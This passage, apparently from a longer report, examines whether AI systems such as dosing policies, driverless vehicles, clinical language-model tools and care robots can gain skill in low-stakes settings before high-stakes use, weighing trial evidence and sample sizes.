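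Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning for insulin dosing, including in a small trial that Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Wang's team used hospital records to build a model of how patients with type 2 diabetes respond to insulin, and trained a dosing policy against that model. They then used the policy to recommend doses for 16 hospital patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. None had severe low blood sugar.

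This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's records, because real patients received the recommended treatment. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients' glucose often improves in hospital anyway, with regular meals and close attention. Although none of the sixteen patients had a severe episode, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 per cent.

Insulin treatment is easier to simulate than sepsis treatment, mainly because doctors understand the physiology better. A few equations describe most of the effect of meals and insulin doses on blood glucose, whereas sepsis has many causes and can affect nearly every organ. Glucose is also a single number that a sensor can record every few minutes, so errors in the model show up quickly. A sepsis patient may die days after the decision that mattered, and the doctor's reasons for that decision may never be recorded.

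The same differences help explain the results for machines. Engineers know how a car brakes on a dry road, and sensors record the result immediately. Engineers know much less about why another driver hesitates, or about a remote worker's attention. A simulator may therefore predict one part of a job well and another badly, which a single realism score doesn't show.

### Forecasts that a real test could prove wrong

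Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same scenes in simulation and in reality and publish every combination of pass and fail. Suppose a developer does this with 1,000 scenes on a test track:

| Result in the simulator | Car passes on the track | Car fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 930 | 10 |
| Fail | 40 | 20 |

The simulator agrees with the track 95 per cent of the time, but it missed ten of the car's 30 real failures. A simulator that passed every scene would agree with the track 97 per cent of the time and miss all 30. The 40 false alarms waste engineers' time, while the ten false passes could kill someone, so a regulator should look at the false passes separately. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of the simulator's passes are false, the developer needs about 300 real tests of scenes the simulator passed, with no failures. Those scenes should include many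 that are close to the limit, because easy ones would make any simulator look reliable.

As with forecasts of injury rates, the developer should register the simulator's predictions before the real tests, so that nobody can adjust the simulator's friction or reaction times afterwards to fit the results. The predictions should cover software that has changed since the simulator was last compared with real driving, because Waymo's tests missed the school-bus fault in such software.

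A hospital could do the same with a sepsis policy. Suppose it estimates from its records that the policy would reduce the death rate from 20 to 16 per cent. It would register that forecast, then randomly assign patients to the policy or to ordinary care. With about 1,450 patients in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If doctors follow the policy's advice, every patient in its group gets the treatment it recommends, so the hospital doesn't need 1.6 million records to find enough patients whose treatment matched the policy. Random assignment also deals with the confounding.

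Doctors would have to be free to refuse a dose they thought dangerous, so the trial would measure the policy together with the doctors supervising it. One success would support that policy but provide little evidence about the next one. Hospitals would have good reason to trust forecasts made from records only after several had proved correct, including some for policies that differed greatly from what doctors already did.

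## Whether skill carries over from low-stakes to high-stakes work

A care home that can allow few real trials and has no simulator it trusts could still buy a robot that has spent years folding laundry, but this makes sense only if that practice makes the robot better at lifting people. Physical Intelligence's espresso and laundry robots improved at jobs they had practised, so their results don't settle whether practice at one job improves a robot's performance at another.

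### Measuring transfer

Earlier practice may reduce the amount of real data the robot needs to reach a given standard, or the number of serious errors it makes after the same amount of real data. If a robot with no earlier practice needs n₀ supervised lifts to reach the standard and a practised one needs n₁, the reduction is 1 − n₁/n₀. For example, if the first robot needs 1,000 lifts and the second needs 300, the reduction is 70 per cent.

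A practised robot may also get more trials. Suppose the home stops testing a robot after five near-falls. A robot that has a near-fall once in 20 lifts gets about 100 lifts, while one that has a near-fall once in 40 gets about 200. A robot that needs 70 per cent fewer trials and gets twice as many a year learns in 15 per cent of the time.

Average competence can improve while rare harms stay just as frequent. Suppose an unpractised robot fails in 1,000 of 10,000 attempts to lift a person. Usually it just has to let go and start again, but five times it drops the person. After a year of practice on laundry, it fails in only 500 of 10,000 lifts but still drops five people. A test of several hundred lifts could detect the improvement but would reveal almost nothing about how often the robot drops people.

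A comparison is fair only if both robots get the same data from the target job. Otherwise, an advantage that came from extra lifting data would seem to come from the laundry training. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers state how much target data each robot had and how the robots differ physically.

### Robots that learned other tasks first

For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute first trained a robot policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public collections. It then trained copies of this policy further on single tasks and compared each copy with a specialist trained only on that task. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

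In simulation, the broadly trained policies needed less than 30 per cent of a new task's data to match the specialists. The team ran the same comparison on one real task, laying a breakfast table. A broadly trained policy given 15 per cent of the demonstrations completed more of the steps than a specialist given all of them, and the specialist never finished the task.

Broad training didn't replace a final stage of training on the task itself. Without that stage, the broad policy was never clearly better than the specialists in eight real-world comparisons, and it was worse in three. Its broad training had included these tasks. The team later found a data-processing error that may have contributed to these results.

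*π0.5* (2025) reports a Physical Intelligence test of which training data help a robot tidy an unfamiliar home. The model was trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus data from fixed-arm robots in other homes, from laboratory tasks and from the web. The team also trained versions without some of these sources and tested each version on four household tasks, with ten attempts at each. Performance fell significantly without either the fixed-arm or the laboratory data, and fell further without both. Removing the web data made no significant difference on these tasks, but the robot became worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled.

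The team also varied the number of homes in the training data from three to 104, while keeping the amount of data constant. With 104 homes, the robot did about as well in the test homes as a version trained in them. Training in other homes therefore gave nearly all the benefit of training in the test homes, though the robot and the tasks were the same in both.

Earlier training seems to help most when there is little data for the target task. *Physical AI* describes RT-1-X, a policy trained on data from many kinds of robot. It beat the original method in four of five domains with little data, but it didn't beat a policy trained for one particular robot when there was plenty of data for that robot. The low-data results are encouraging for high-stakes work, which usually has little data.

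Robots can also learn from recordings of people. *EWAM* (2026) compares real-robot results after different kinds of first training:

| First training | Demonstrations of the new tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | 90 by robots | 70 per cent |
| Robot data | 60 by robots, 30 by people | 40 per cent |
| Human data | 60 by robots, 30 by people | 60 per cent |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same demonstrations of the new tasks. Training first on human data raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the policy with 90 robot demonstrations still did better. The round figures may come from few attempts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. *EgoX* (2026) also keeps the target demonstrations the same, and reports that initial training worked best when it combined recordings of people with data from other robots and from the target robot's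 other tasks.

Faster learning doesn't always mean that a robot needs less data. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), researchers left one walking robot out of the first training and then trained a policy for it from recorded data. Earlier training on the other robots made the later training much faster for one four-legged robot and two two-legged ones. But the recordings already existed, so the clearest saving was in computing, which a care home doesn't lack.

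None of these experiments measured rare harms. The Toyota team ran 50 attempts for each real task and policy, and 50 attempts without a serious accident would be compatible with an accident rate of almost 6 per cent. The team also tried to choose tasks that the policies would complete about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to detect at that rate. In the π0.5 tests, a robot earned a point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink. It lost no points for chipping the dish or bumping into the furniture. The experiments are good evidence that practice on some tasks reduces the data needed to learn others, but both the practice tasks and the test tasks were low-stakes.

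### Vehicles that began where less could go wrong

Nuro and Kodiak, two American companies, each reduced the stakes before trying the most dangerous kind of driverless work. Two engineers from Google's self-driving project founded Nuro in 2016 and built small delivery vehicles with no seats. The R2, which received a federal exemption from some design rules in 2020, had a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Because it carried no people, it could brake hard or hit a post to avoid a cyclist without injuring a passenger. But it still drove among pedestrians who hadn't agreed to take part, so its work was only partly low-stakes.

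Nuro later began licensing its software for passenger vehicles. In July 2025 it announced a plan with Uber and the carmaker Lucid for at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. Delivery vehicles and robotaxis both have to recognise cyclists, predict what they will do and give way at junctions, so Nuro could probably reuse much of that skill. It had to adapt the software to a heavier and faster car, and a robotaxi also has to brake comfortably and let people out somewhere safe. Nuro had also tested its software in ordinary cars with safety drivers, so a successful robotaxi wouldn't show how much the delivery work had helped.

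Kodiak began hauling freight on Texas highways with safety drivers in 2019. It later removed the driver for the first time on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region where its trucks carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions. In 2025 it was planning driverless highway trips for the second half of 2026. On the private roads, Kodiak could learn how to run a truck with nobody in the cab, including how to stop it safely after a fault and how to keep sensors working in dust. It could get much less practice there with fast traffic. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so on the same surface a truck needs more than ten times the distance to brake from 65 miles per hour as from 20, and must detect a stopped car from much farther away.

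Kodiak's rival Aurora concentrated on highways and began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. So a company can run driverless trucks on highways without first doing so somewhere easier. But Aurora had more money, so the comparison doesn't show that Kodiak's route was slower for a company of its size.

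Nuro and Kodiak each market a single driving system for several kinds of vehicle, which implies that skill carries over. Outsiders mostly can't check this yet. They would need the number of miles driven, human takeovers and crashes at each stage, and the same figures for a similar company that skipped the easier stage.

### Language models in clinics

General language models have learned a lot of medicine without treating anyone. They learn mostly by predicting text, then practise tasks such as answering questions and writing programs, where a bad attempt does little harm. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used the general model GPT-4o, from OpenAI, in a tool called AI Consult. Penda wrote instructions for the model that included Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of when to raise an alert, but didn't retrain it on Penda's own patients.

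AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but makes every decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits.

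| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28 per cent | 19 per cent | 32 per cent (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 35 per cent | 31 per cent | 10 per cent (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35 per cent | 29 per cent | 16 per cent (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57 per cent | 49 per cent | 13 per cent (7 to 18) |

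The error rates in the two middle columns are calculated from two figures that Korom and colleagues report: the reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The reductions cover the main seven weeks of the study. In the month before, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved, so some of the later benefit depended on that effort. OpenAI paid for the study, and several OpenAI employees were co-authors.

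The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others told Penda they weren't feeling better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients. Its safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. If staff would have noticed and reported every such case, the rule of three puts the rate of harm from the advice below one in 6,900, based on about 20,600 visits.

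A randomised trial in 2026 measured patients' results more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The authors included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others.

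After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result partly because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit but does not establish one. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, a trial in a setting like this would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement.

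Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis rose by about as much. But prescriptions for antibiotics and malaria drugs were no better. The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In 716 of those 1,000 visits, they thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified, which is worrying because the clinician is meant to filter out bad advice.

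An experiment in Nigeria may explain why better notes didn't clearly lead to better health. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the researchers could test it with real patients at little risk.

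The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients noticed little or no improvement. The model's advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It didn't help them detect significantly more disease.

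The model had only the health worker's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms recorded by the doctor, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Better observation would therefore help, but the model's judgement was also weaker than that of a doctor in the room.

Language models have acquired broad medical competence without experimenting on patients, which strongly supports the second view. But other people had already done the experimenting, and medical textbooks and journals record what happened to millions of patients. The models therefore also support the third view, that recorded data can replace many new trials. A lifting robot has far less written material to learn from, because no comparable literature describes the exact forces and movements of a safe lift.

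The trial also measured serious harm directly. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other went into hospital or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted interval runs from 70 per cent lower odds of these outcomes with the tool to 94 per cent higher. Even this large trial had too few cases to rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds, though nothing in its results suggests that it does.

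### Mathematics, code and medical reasoning

Mathematics and programming are among the safest fields for an AI system to practise in. If that practice improved reasoning in general, developers could improve medical systems without involving any patients.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and tested them on other kinds of task. Only some had carried their gains over to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their skill better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, regardless of size or design. This supports the second view, which depends on skills learned through trial and error being useful elsewhere.

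Training on code seems to improve general reasoning less than people once thought. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on carefully separated kinds of text. Standalone programs made the models much better at programming but not at reasoning generally, and training on them traded off against performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Text that mixed code or mathematics with ordinary-language explanations better accounted for the gains that others had credited to code.

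Medicine needs a lot of knowledge, so a model that spends more of its training on pure code might get worse at diagnosis. This is an inference from general results. To test it directly, researchers could compare otherwise identical models, trained with and without the extra code or mathematics, on the same patients' cases. Even a model that reasoned better from the notes would lack any information the health worker had failed to notice.

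### Events missing from the early work

The main objection to learning first in low-stakes work is that it may lack the events that make the later work dangerous. A robot that moves laundry never has to respond to a person fainting, and a driverless delivery vehicle has no passengers who might step out into a cycle lane.

Suppose a new robot that lifts people seriously harms ten of them in 10,000 lifts. Six of these accidents happen because the robot misjudges a distance or a grip, and four because the person faints or grabs its arm. If years of practice on laundry prevent 90 per cent of the first kind and none of the second, the robot still harms an average of 4.6 people per 10,000 lifts. Preventing 90 per cent of the remaining misjudgements would reduce this only to about 4.1, and no amount of practice on laundry could bring it below four.

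Earlier practice can also make a robot worse. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time, well below the specialist. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. That failure was harmless here, but it could do harm if it happened halfway through a lift.

Supporters of the second view can reply that varied practice teaches a robot to cope with surprises in general. The Toyota team found some evidence for this. Under familiar conditions, the broadly trained policies clearly beat the specialists on three of 16 simulated tasks from their earlier training. When the team changed the conditions, the broadly trained policies clearly beat them on ten of the 16. In the real tests, however, the team changed things such as the objects and the workstation, which is very different from a person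 fainting.

Text covers more rare events than laundry does, because people write about unusual disasters. In the first Penda study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. For one of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who later died, the tool had raised several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, although the model had never treated such a patient. Whether an early domain prepares a system for danger therefore depends on which events it contains, and a domain can describe a dangerous event without anyone being hurt. However, like the common sense a robot gets from a language model, a description may help a system recognise an emergency but not handle one physically.

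### An experiment with equal data

A developer could test whether low-stakes practice makes a robot that lifts people safer by training 20 policies with the same design. Ten would first learn laundry and warehouse packing, and the other ten would skip that practice. Every policy would then get the same 200 demonstrations of lifting, the same safety limit, and the same number of supervised attempts, first with a weighted dummy and then with healthy volunteers. The operators who decide when to intervene wouldn't know which policy was running.

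Ten policies in each group are better than one because training runs can differ by chance. Toyota's statistics account for the uncertainty in testing a finished policy, but not for the variation between training runs. The developer should also repeat the comparison with 50 and 800 demonstrations. If the practised robots are ahead at 50 but not at 800, the early practice reduces the number of demonstrations needed but doesn't make the final robot better.

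The developer would count ordinary failures and serious errors separately. To test for serious errors, people who know about falls but haven't seen the early training data would write a list of emergencies, such as knees giving way or a hand grabbing the robot's arm. The robots would face these only with the dummy. If the unpractised robots mishandle 10 per cent of these scenes and early practice halves that rate, testing each group on about 430 scenes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need somewhat more scenes if the policies within it differ a lot. Detecting the same halving in ordinary lifts, where a serious error might happen once in 10,000, would take about 470,000 lifts for each group.

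A third group of robots could do the same early jobs with more going wrong, such as boxes whose weight shifts in mid-air or people who pull on the laundry while the robot folds it. If this group handled the falling dummy better than the robots whose practice went more smoothly, developers should choose early jobs in which many different things go wrong, even if those jobs produce fewer hours of data.

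## How much of elder care a robot can learn without frail people

Most robot training data come from places with no people present, as Wu, Tong and colleagues observe in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, a paper from the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. The people who most need a robot's help are the least represented in these data. RT-1, an earlier robot model, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations collected over 17 months, and no care home could ask its residents to take part in anything similar. How much a robot can learn about elder care without frail people depends on the task.

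### What a mistake does in each kind of care

| Task | A bad mistake | What a robot can practise without frail people | What depends on the frail person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching and cleaning | Leaving something where she will trip on it | Nearly everything, in empty rooms | Where she walks and what she holds on to |
| Handing over objects and medicines | Giving the wrong tablet or a second dose | Finding, gripping and passing things | Weak hands, poor memory |
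| Feeding | Choking her | Scooping, and bringing a spoon to a dummy or volunteer | How well she swallows, why she turns her head away |
| Dressing | Forcing a stiff shoulder | Pulling sleeves onto simulated arms, mannequins and volunteers | Stiffness, pain, tremor |
| Bathing | Tearing her skin, letting her slip | Wiping mannequins and volunteers | Fragile skin, sore places, embarrassment |
| Lifting or steadying | Dropping her | Moving weighted dummies and volunteers who act weak | Balance, fainting, fear |

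Fetching and cleaning are the elder-care tasks a robot can learn with the least involvement from frail people. According to Stanford's *Researchers prepare robots for an aging society*, a one-armed prototype called TidyBot put away 85 per cent of items correctly. Putting a shirt in the wrong drawer does no harm. A sock dropped on the stairs could cause a fall, but a robot can learn to keep floors clear in anybody's home.

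A robot can use sweets to practise handing over medicines, but deciding whether to hand them over is harder. A woman with dementia may ask for her tablet again ten minutes after taking it, which healthy volunteers rarely do. A robot that only brings the dose to a carer doesn't have to make this decision.

### Simulated homes and young volunteers

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the data needed by separating a skill, such as feeding, from the rules for doing it near people. Their system, E2-CARE, builds a 3D model of the room, the person, and the robot, including any tool it is holding. Designers write the safety rules in advance. A language model adds preferences that suit the situation, such as not blocking the person's view of the television.

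Each rule is expressed as a number, h, much like the one in Capone and colleagues' method, and the robot is keeping the rule as long as h is zero or more. Many times a second, the controller looks for the movement that satisfies every safety rule and is closest to the one the skill specifies. It can break a preference if it has to, but the penalty grows with the size of the breach.

The team tested this in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table shows how much of the time the robot kept every rule, both with its own perception and with perfect information about the scene.

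| Simulated task | Own perception | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person who is watching television | 96 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Cooking near the person | 92 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Combing the hair of a person who is watching television | 87 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Washing a person on a bathtub chair | 75 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Washing a person in bed | 66 per cent | 74 per cent |

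Washing a person in bed was the hardest task, and perfect information removed less than a quarter of the violations. Because the controller puts safety first, many violations were probably of preferences, so the figures don't measure injuries. But a rule about keeping a distance also helps less with washing, because the robot has to touch the person the whole time.

Wu and colleagues then tested feeding and cooking with real robots and five volunteers per scenario, aged 20 to 26. At a shared meal, the volunteers rated the system as safer and better behaved than a version without the rules. The team didn't test the version without the rules when the robot was holding a knife. It also didn't test washing or combing, the task with the weakest simulated results, with real people.

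### Dressing

Robot-assisted dressing has a longer record of tests with people. Help with dressing is also a common need. A 2016 American study found that 92 per cent of nursing-home residents and people receiving care at home needed it.

*Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) trained robots to put a hospital gown on simulated people with different physical capabilities. The policies had six seconds to finish and often learned to move very fast. That could be a problem on a real robot, so the researchers tested slower versions and measured the force on the simulated body.

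Four years later, in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation to pull a sleeve up one arm, using 6,075 combinations of arm position and garment, and then tried it on real people. On a mannequin it succeeded in all 50 trials, where success meant covering a marker four fifths of the way up the upper arm. With 17 volunteers aged 19 to 29, who held their arms still, it succeeded in 57 per cent of 425 trials.

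By the rule of three, 50 successes in a row with the mannequin suggest a failure rate below 6 per cent, but the failure rate with people was 43 per cent. The mannequin had only one arm position and the volunteers had five, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the mannequin test poorly predicted how the robot would perform with healthy young adults, who are much easier to dress than most care-home residents. On average, the robot still covered 86 per cent of the length of the volunteers' arms, so many of the failures were near the shoulder.

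The simulator-trained policy used only camera data, so it could not detect a sleeve pulling hard on an arm. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) added a second model, trained on force measurements from 11 people. This model predicts the force of each proposed movement and rejects those that would exceed a limit. In tests on ten other people, the robot broke the force limit significantly less than with the two comparison methods.

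People also move while someone dresses them. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) couldn't train a robot to handle this in simulation, because their simulator became unstable when an arm moved inside a garment. They had the simulator-trained policy dress eight people, aged 21 to 29, who moved their arms during 192 trials. They then retrained the policy on the results, with force readings as an extra input.

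The new policy covered 85 per cent of the arm on average in 168 trials with 12 people aged 21 to 39. It did worst, at 60 per cent, when people lowered their arms. The garment hid the arm from the camera, the sleeve caught under the elbow, and some people pulled the robot down with them. In another failure, the robot turned towards the shoulder before the sleeve had reached the elbow.

*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the policy for its real robot without a simulator. An operator gave 210 demonstrations by remote control on people who kept still. During dressing, a separate program tracks the uncovered part of the arm and shifts the robot's path when the arm moves. The robot covered 88 per cent of the arm on average in 36 trials with nine volunteers, but only 50 per cent when they reached out to take an object.

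These results with moving arms are about as good as the 2023 results with still arms, which is good progress from a few hundred real-world trials or demonstrations. But all three robots started with the garment already in the gripper and dressed only one arm. A carer also has to finish the job when the sleeve stops short of the shoulder.

### Feeding and washing older people

In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on 18 people aged 74 to 90 in an independent living community. It fed them applesauce, scratched their forearms and wiped them with a dry washcloth. The participants could tell it to move elsewhere, speed up or press harder, and a language model turned their words into changes to the robot's movements.

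The robot never moved its hand faster than ten centimetres a second. Its designers deliberately had it start feeding slowly, and people asked it to go three or four times as fast. So a cautious designer may misjudge what older people want, and a single session with a few of them can correct the mistake.

Each person also tried a version that listened and paused but changed nothing. With scratching, people noticed that it hadn't done what they asked. With wiping, at least three quarters of the success ratings were five or more out of seven, and the ratings weren't significantly lower than those for the version that did what they asked. Some people said they had felt the force change when it hadn't.

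This is a serious problem for learning on the job, because a robot that used people's comments as its reward for gentle washing might be praised for a change it never made. It needs its own force readings, and somebody has to check the skin afterwards. Speech is also a slow way to prevent harm, because the robot paused only once the person had finished speaking. At full speed, it could move 20 centimetres during a two-second sentence.

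The participants were old, but they lived independently, and the tasks were easier versions of real care tasks. Applesauce needs no chewing, and a dry cloth on a forearm involves no slippery skin or undressing. Ingenia's *The future of assistive robots* points out that a feeding robot must also wait while a person is chewing or talking. A robot can learn that timing with volunteers at an ordinary meal, but they can't safely imitate someone who gets food in the windpipe without coughing.

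### How force limits and soft hardware permit more trials

Hao and colleagues stopped a trial if the force exceeded 18 newtons, about the weight of 1.8 kilograms. A snagged sleeve therefore ended only that trial and probably didn't hurt the volunteer, so the researchers could start another almost at once. While collecting training data, they ran 24 trials in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Stopping trials early in this way allows some of the quick revision that caution otherwise prevents.

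A force limit that suits one person may be dangerous for another. Sun and colleagues set theirs at 120 newtons, nearly seven times the 18-newton limit, though on a different robot. The effect on skin also depends on the area over which the force is spread. Over 60 square centimetres of sleeve, 18 newtons produces a pressure of 0.3 newtons per square centimetre. If the edge of a gripper applies the same force to one square centimetre, the pressure is 60 times higher.

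Soft hardware reduces the force of a collision before any sensor can react. Suppose the moving part of a robot's arm has mass m and speed v, and its padding and joints give way like a spring of stiffness k. If it hits someone who can't move back, and the motors stop pushing, all its energy goes into the spring. The peak force is then

F = v × √(mk).

A robot arm with a mass of four kilograms, a speed of 0.1 metres a second and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre hits with a peak force of 20 newtons. Reducing the stiffness to 400 newtons per metre lowers the peak force to four newtons. The soft arm could therefore move five times as fast as the stiff one and hit no harder, which would allow more trials in a day.

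Softness makes a robot arm less precise, as Ingenia explains. A push of four newtons moves a stiff arm by less than half a millimetre and a soft one by a centimetre. A centimetre is acceptable when wiping a forearm but less so when guiding a spoon into someone's mouth.

Better sensors can reduce this conflict. Monroe Kennedy's laboratory at Stanford has built soft robot fingertips with internal cameras that detect how the surface stretches on contact. The fingertips can pick up blackberries without bruising them. A robot with such fingertips could record small differences in grip while practicing on fruit, where mistakes do little harm, but it would still need data from people to learn which grips bruise an arm.

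### Lifting and steadying

Force limits make a task safer to practise only if the robot can safely stop or let go. A robot that bears half the weight of a 60-kilogram woman has to push with about 295 newtons, more than 16 times Hao and colleagues' limit, and it can't safely stop halfway. Its sensors have to distinguish a dangerous force from a necessary one, and the difference depends on where the robot is holding her and what her legs are doing.

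Allison Okamura's laboratory at Stanford, with collaborators at MIT, uses inflatable tubes instead of hard arms. The tubes unroll from the tip, so they can slide under a person with very little friction and then lift the person out of bed. The laboratory has also made a sheet that grows under a person lying down, to help a single carer move them. Such devices should spread the person's weight and reduce the risk to skin, but the person could still faint or panic while in the air.

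There is less evidence from people for lifting than for dressing. Ban and colleagues tested their standing-up robot on one able-bodied volunteer in the final trial, and the humanoid that learned to reposition a person in bed practised on an eight-kilogram mannequin. A weighted dummy can show whether the robot's motors and grip are strong enough, but not how the robot would respond if a person grabbed the bed rail.

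### What healthy volunteers leave out

No dressing volunteer with a reported age was over 39. Sun and colleagues give their volunteers' heights but not their ages or health. A reasonable objection is that these tests leave out the people a robot is most likely to hurt.

Hao and colleagues partly answer this by using large arm movements as a stress test for tremors, muscle spasms and shifts in posture. This is a sensible substitute for unpredictable movement, but it doesn't imitate an arm that won't rise above chest height or skin that tears when a sleeve drags across it.

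More trials on the same volunteers can't fill this gap. Suppose one care-home resident in 20 has skin that tears under a force most people barely notice. A test on 12 young adults will include nobody like that, whether they do 20 trials each or 2,000. A random sample of 12 residents has a 54 per cent chance of missing them all. The sample would need 59 residents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, so the home should deliberately pick people with fragile skin.

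Tests on healthy young adults can still be a good guide to how some devices will help older people. Steve Collins's laboratory at Stanford built a powered ankle brace that helps people walk. Young adults who wore it outdoors walked 9 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy. According to Collins, people in their seventies and eighties had similar gains on a treadmill.

Collins had a worse result with an artificial foot he spent five years developing as a student. It worked perfectly as a machine but made walking harder for the amputees it was meant to help. Both cases concern average effort, which a short test can measure. They provide no evidence about rare injuries, where the difference between young and frail bodies probably matters most.

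In both Wang and colleagues' 2023 study and Hao and colleagues' tests, volunteers could ask to end a trial at any time. A resident with advanced dementia may not understand what the robot is doing, and may resist it without being able to say why. A robot trained on cooperative volunteers might treat her resistance as an arm movement to work around, when it should stop and call a carer.

### Robots in homes and care institutions

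Ordinary use doesn't yet produce much data on these problems. Ingenia describes companion robots as the most mature kind of care robot. The best known is PARO, a furry robot seal that costs about £6,000. Some machines that help people eat are also on sale. In January 2024, a research group tested talking robots in a Paris hospital, where they greeted patients and gave directions. Data from these robots can help developers learn how older people talk to machines, but not how a robot should hold a person.

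The physical helpers in Stanford's April 2026 account are mostly prototypes. Kennedy says people are still waiting for a robot that can match the one in a 2012 film at folding laundry, washing dishes or helping someone dress. A colleague expects an outdoor walking companion in the next few years.

Research on physical care has used remote operation mainly to collect training examples. In Sun and colleagues' study, an operator gave every demonstration and controlled the humanoid in every trial with the mannequin. The dressing and feeding robots worked by themselves in the tests with people.

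A care home could use remotely operated robots to collect data that volunteers can't provide. If an operator used a robot to dress one resident every morning and evening, it would take 105 days to record as many demonstrations as Sun and colleagues had. With 20 residents it would take just over five days, and the data would cover 20 different bodies. The operator's skill would protect the residents during this first stage, but the data would include few mistakes, so the robot would learn little about recovering from them.

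Some disabled people could also guide the robot themselves. Henry Evans, whom a stroke left paralysed and unable to speak, used a research robot to shave, play games and scratch itches. When the person being shaved also directs the robot, the data include a judgement about comfort that no remote operator can make. This requires reliable feeling and a clear mind, which many care-home residents lack.

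### Which tasks still need trials with patients

Through low-stakes practice, a robot could learn nearly all of fetching and cleaning, and most of the movement in handing things over. Such practice could also prepare it to feed people who swallow normally and can turn away when they have had enough. A swallowing specialist would have to supervise the robot's first attempts to feed anyone else.

Practice on volunteers could also give a dressing robot most of its skill with sleeves. It should then work with older people who have stiff shoulders but can tell a carer as soon as something hurts, and only later with people who can't. Research on washing is less advanced, because the tests with older people used a dry cloth on one forearm. A robot could practise with soap and water on volunteers, but nobody could set the right pressure for patients with fragile skin until some of them took part.

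Lifting is the task a robot most needs to practise with patients, and the hardest to try with them. A carer could reduce the danger by putting the patient in a slack harness attached to a ceiling hoist, which would catch her if she fell more than a few centimetres. The robot could then collect data on how a frail person moves when she starts to fall, which no dummy or volunteer can supply. The harness wouldn't protect her arms from bruises. She might also lean differently because she knew it would hold her, so some later trials would have to be done without it.

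## How much harm may be risked in order to learn sooner

A trial without the harness could injure the patient who takes part, while most of the benefit would go to people the robot lifts later. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to ask her to take that risk. Some would weigh it against the injuries that will happen while everyone waits for a better system. Others think it is wrong to expose anyone to avoidable risk for the later benefit of others, especially a bystander who never agreed.

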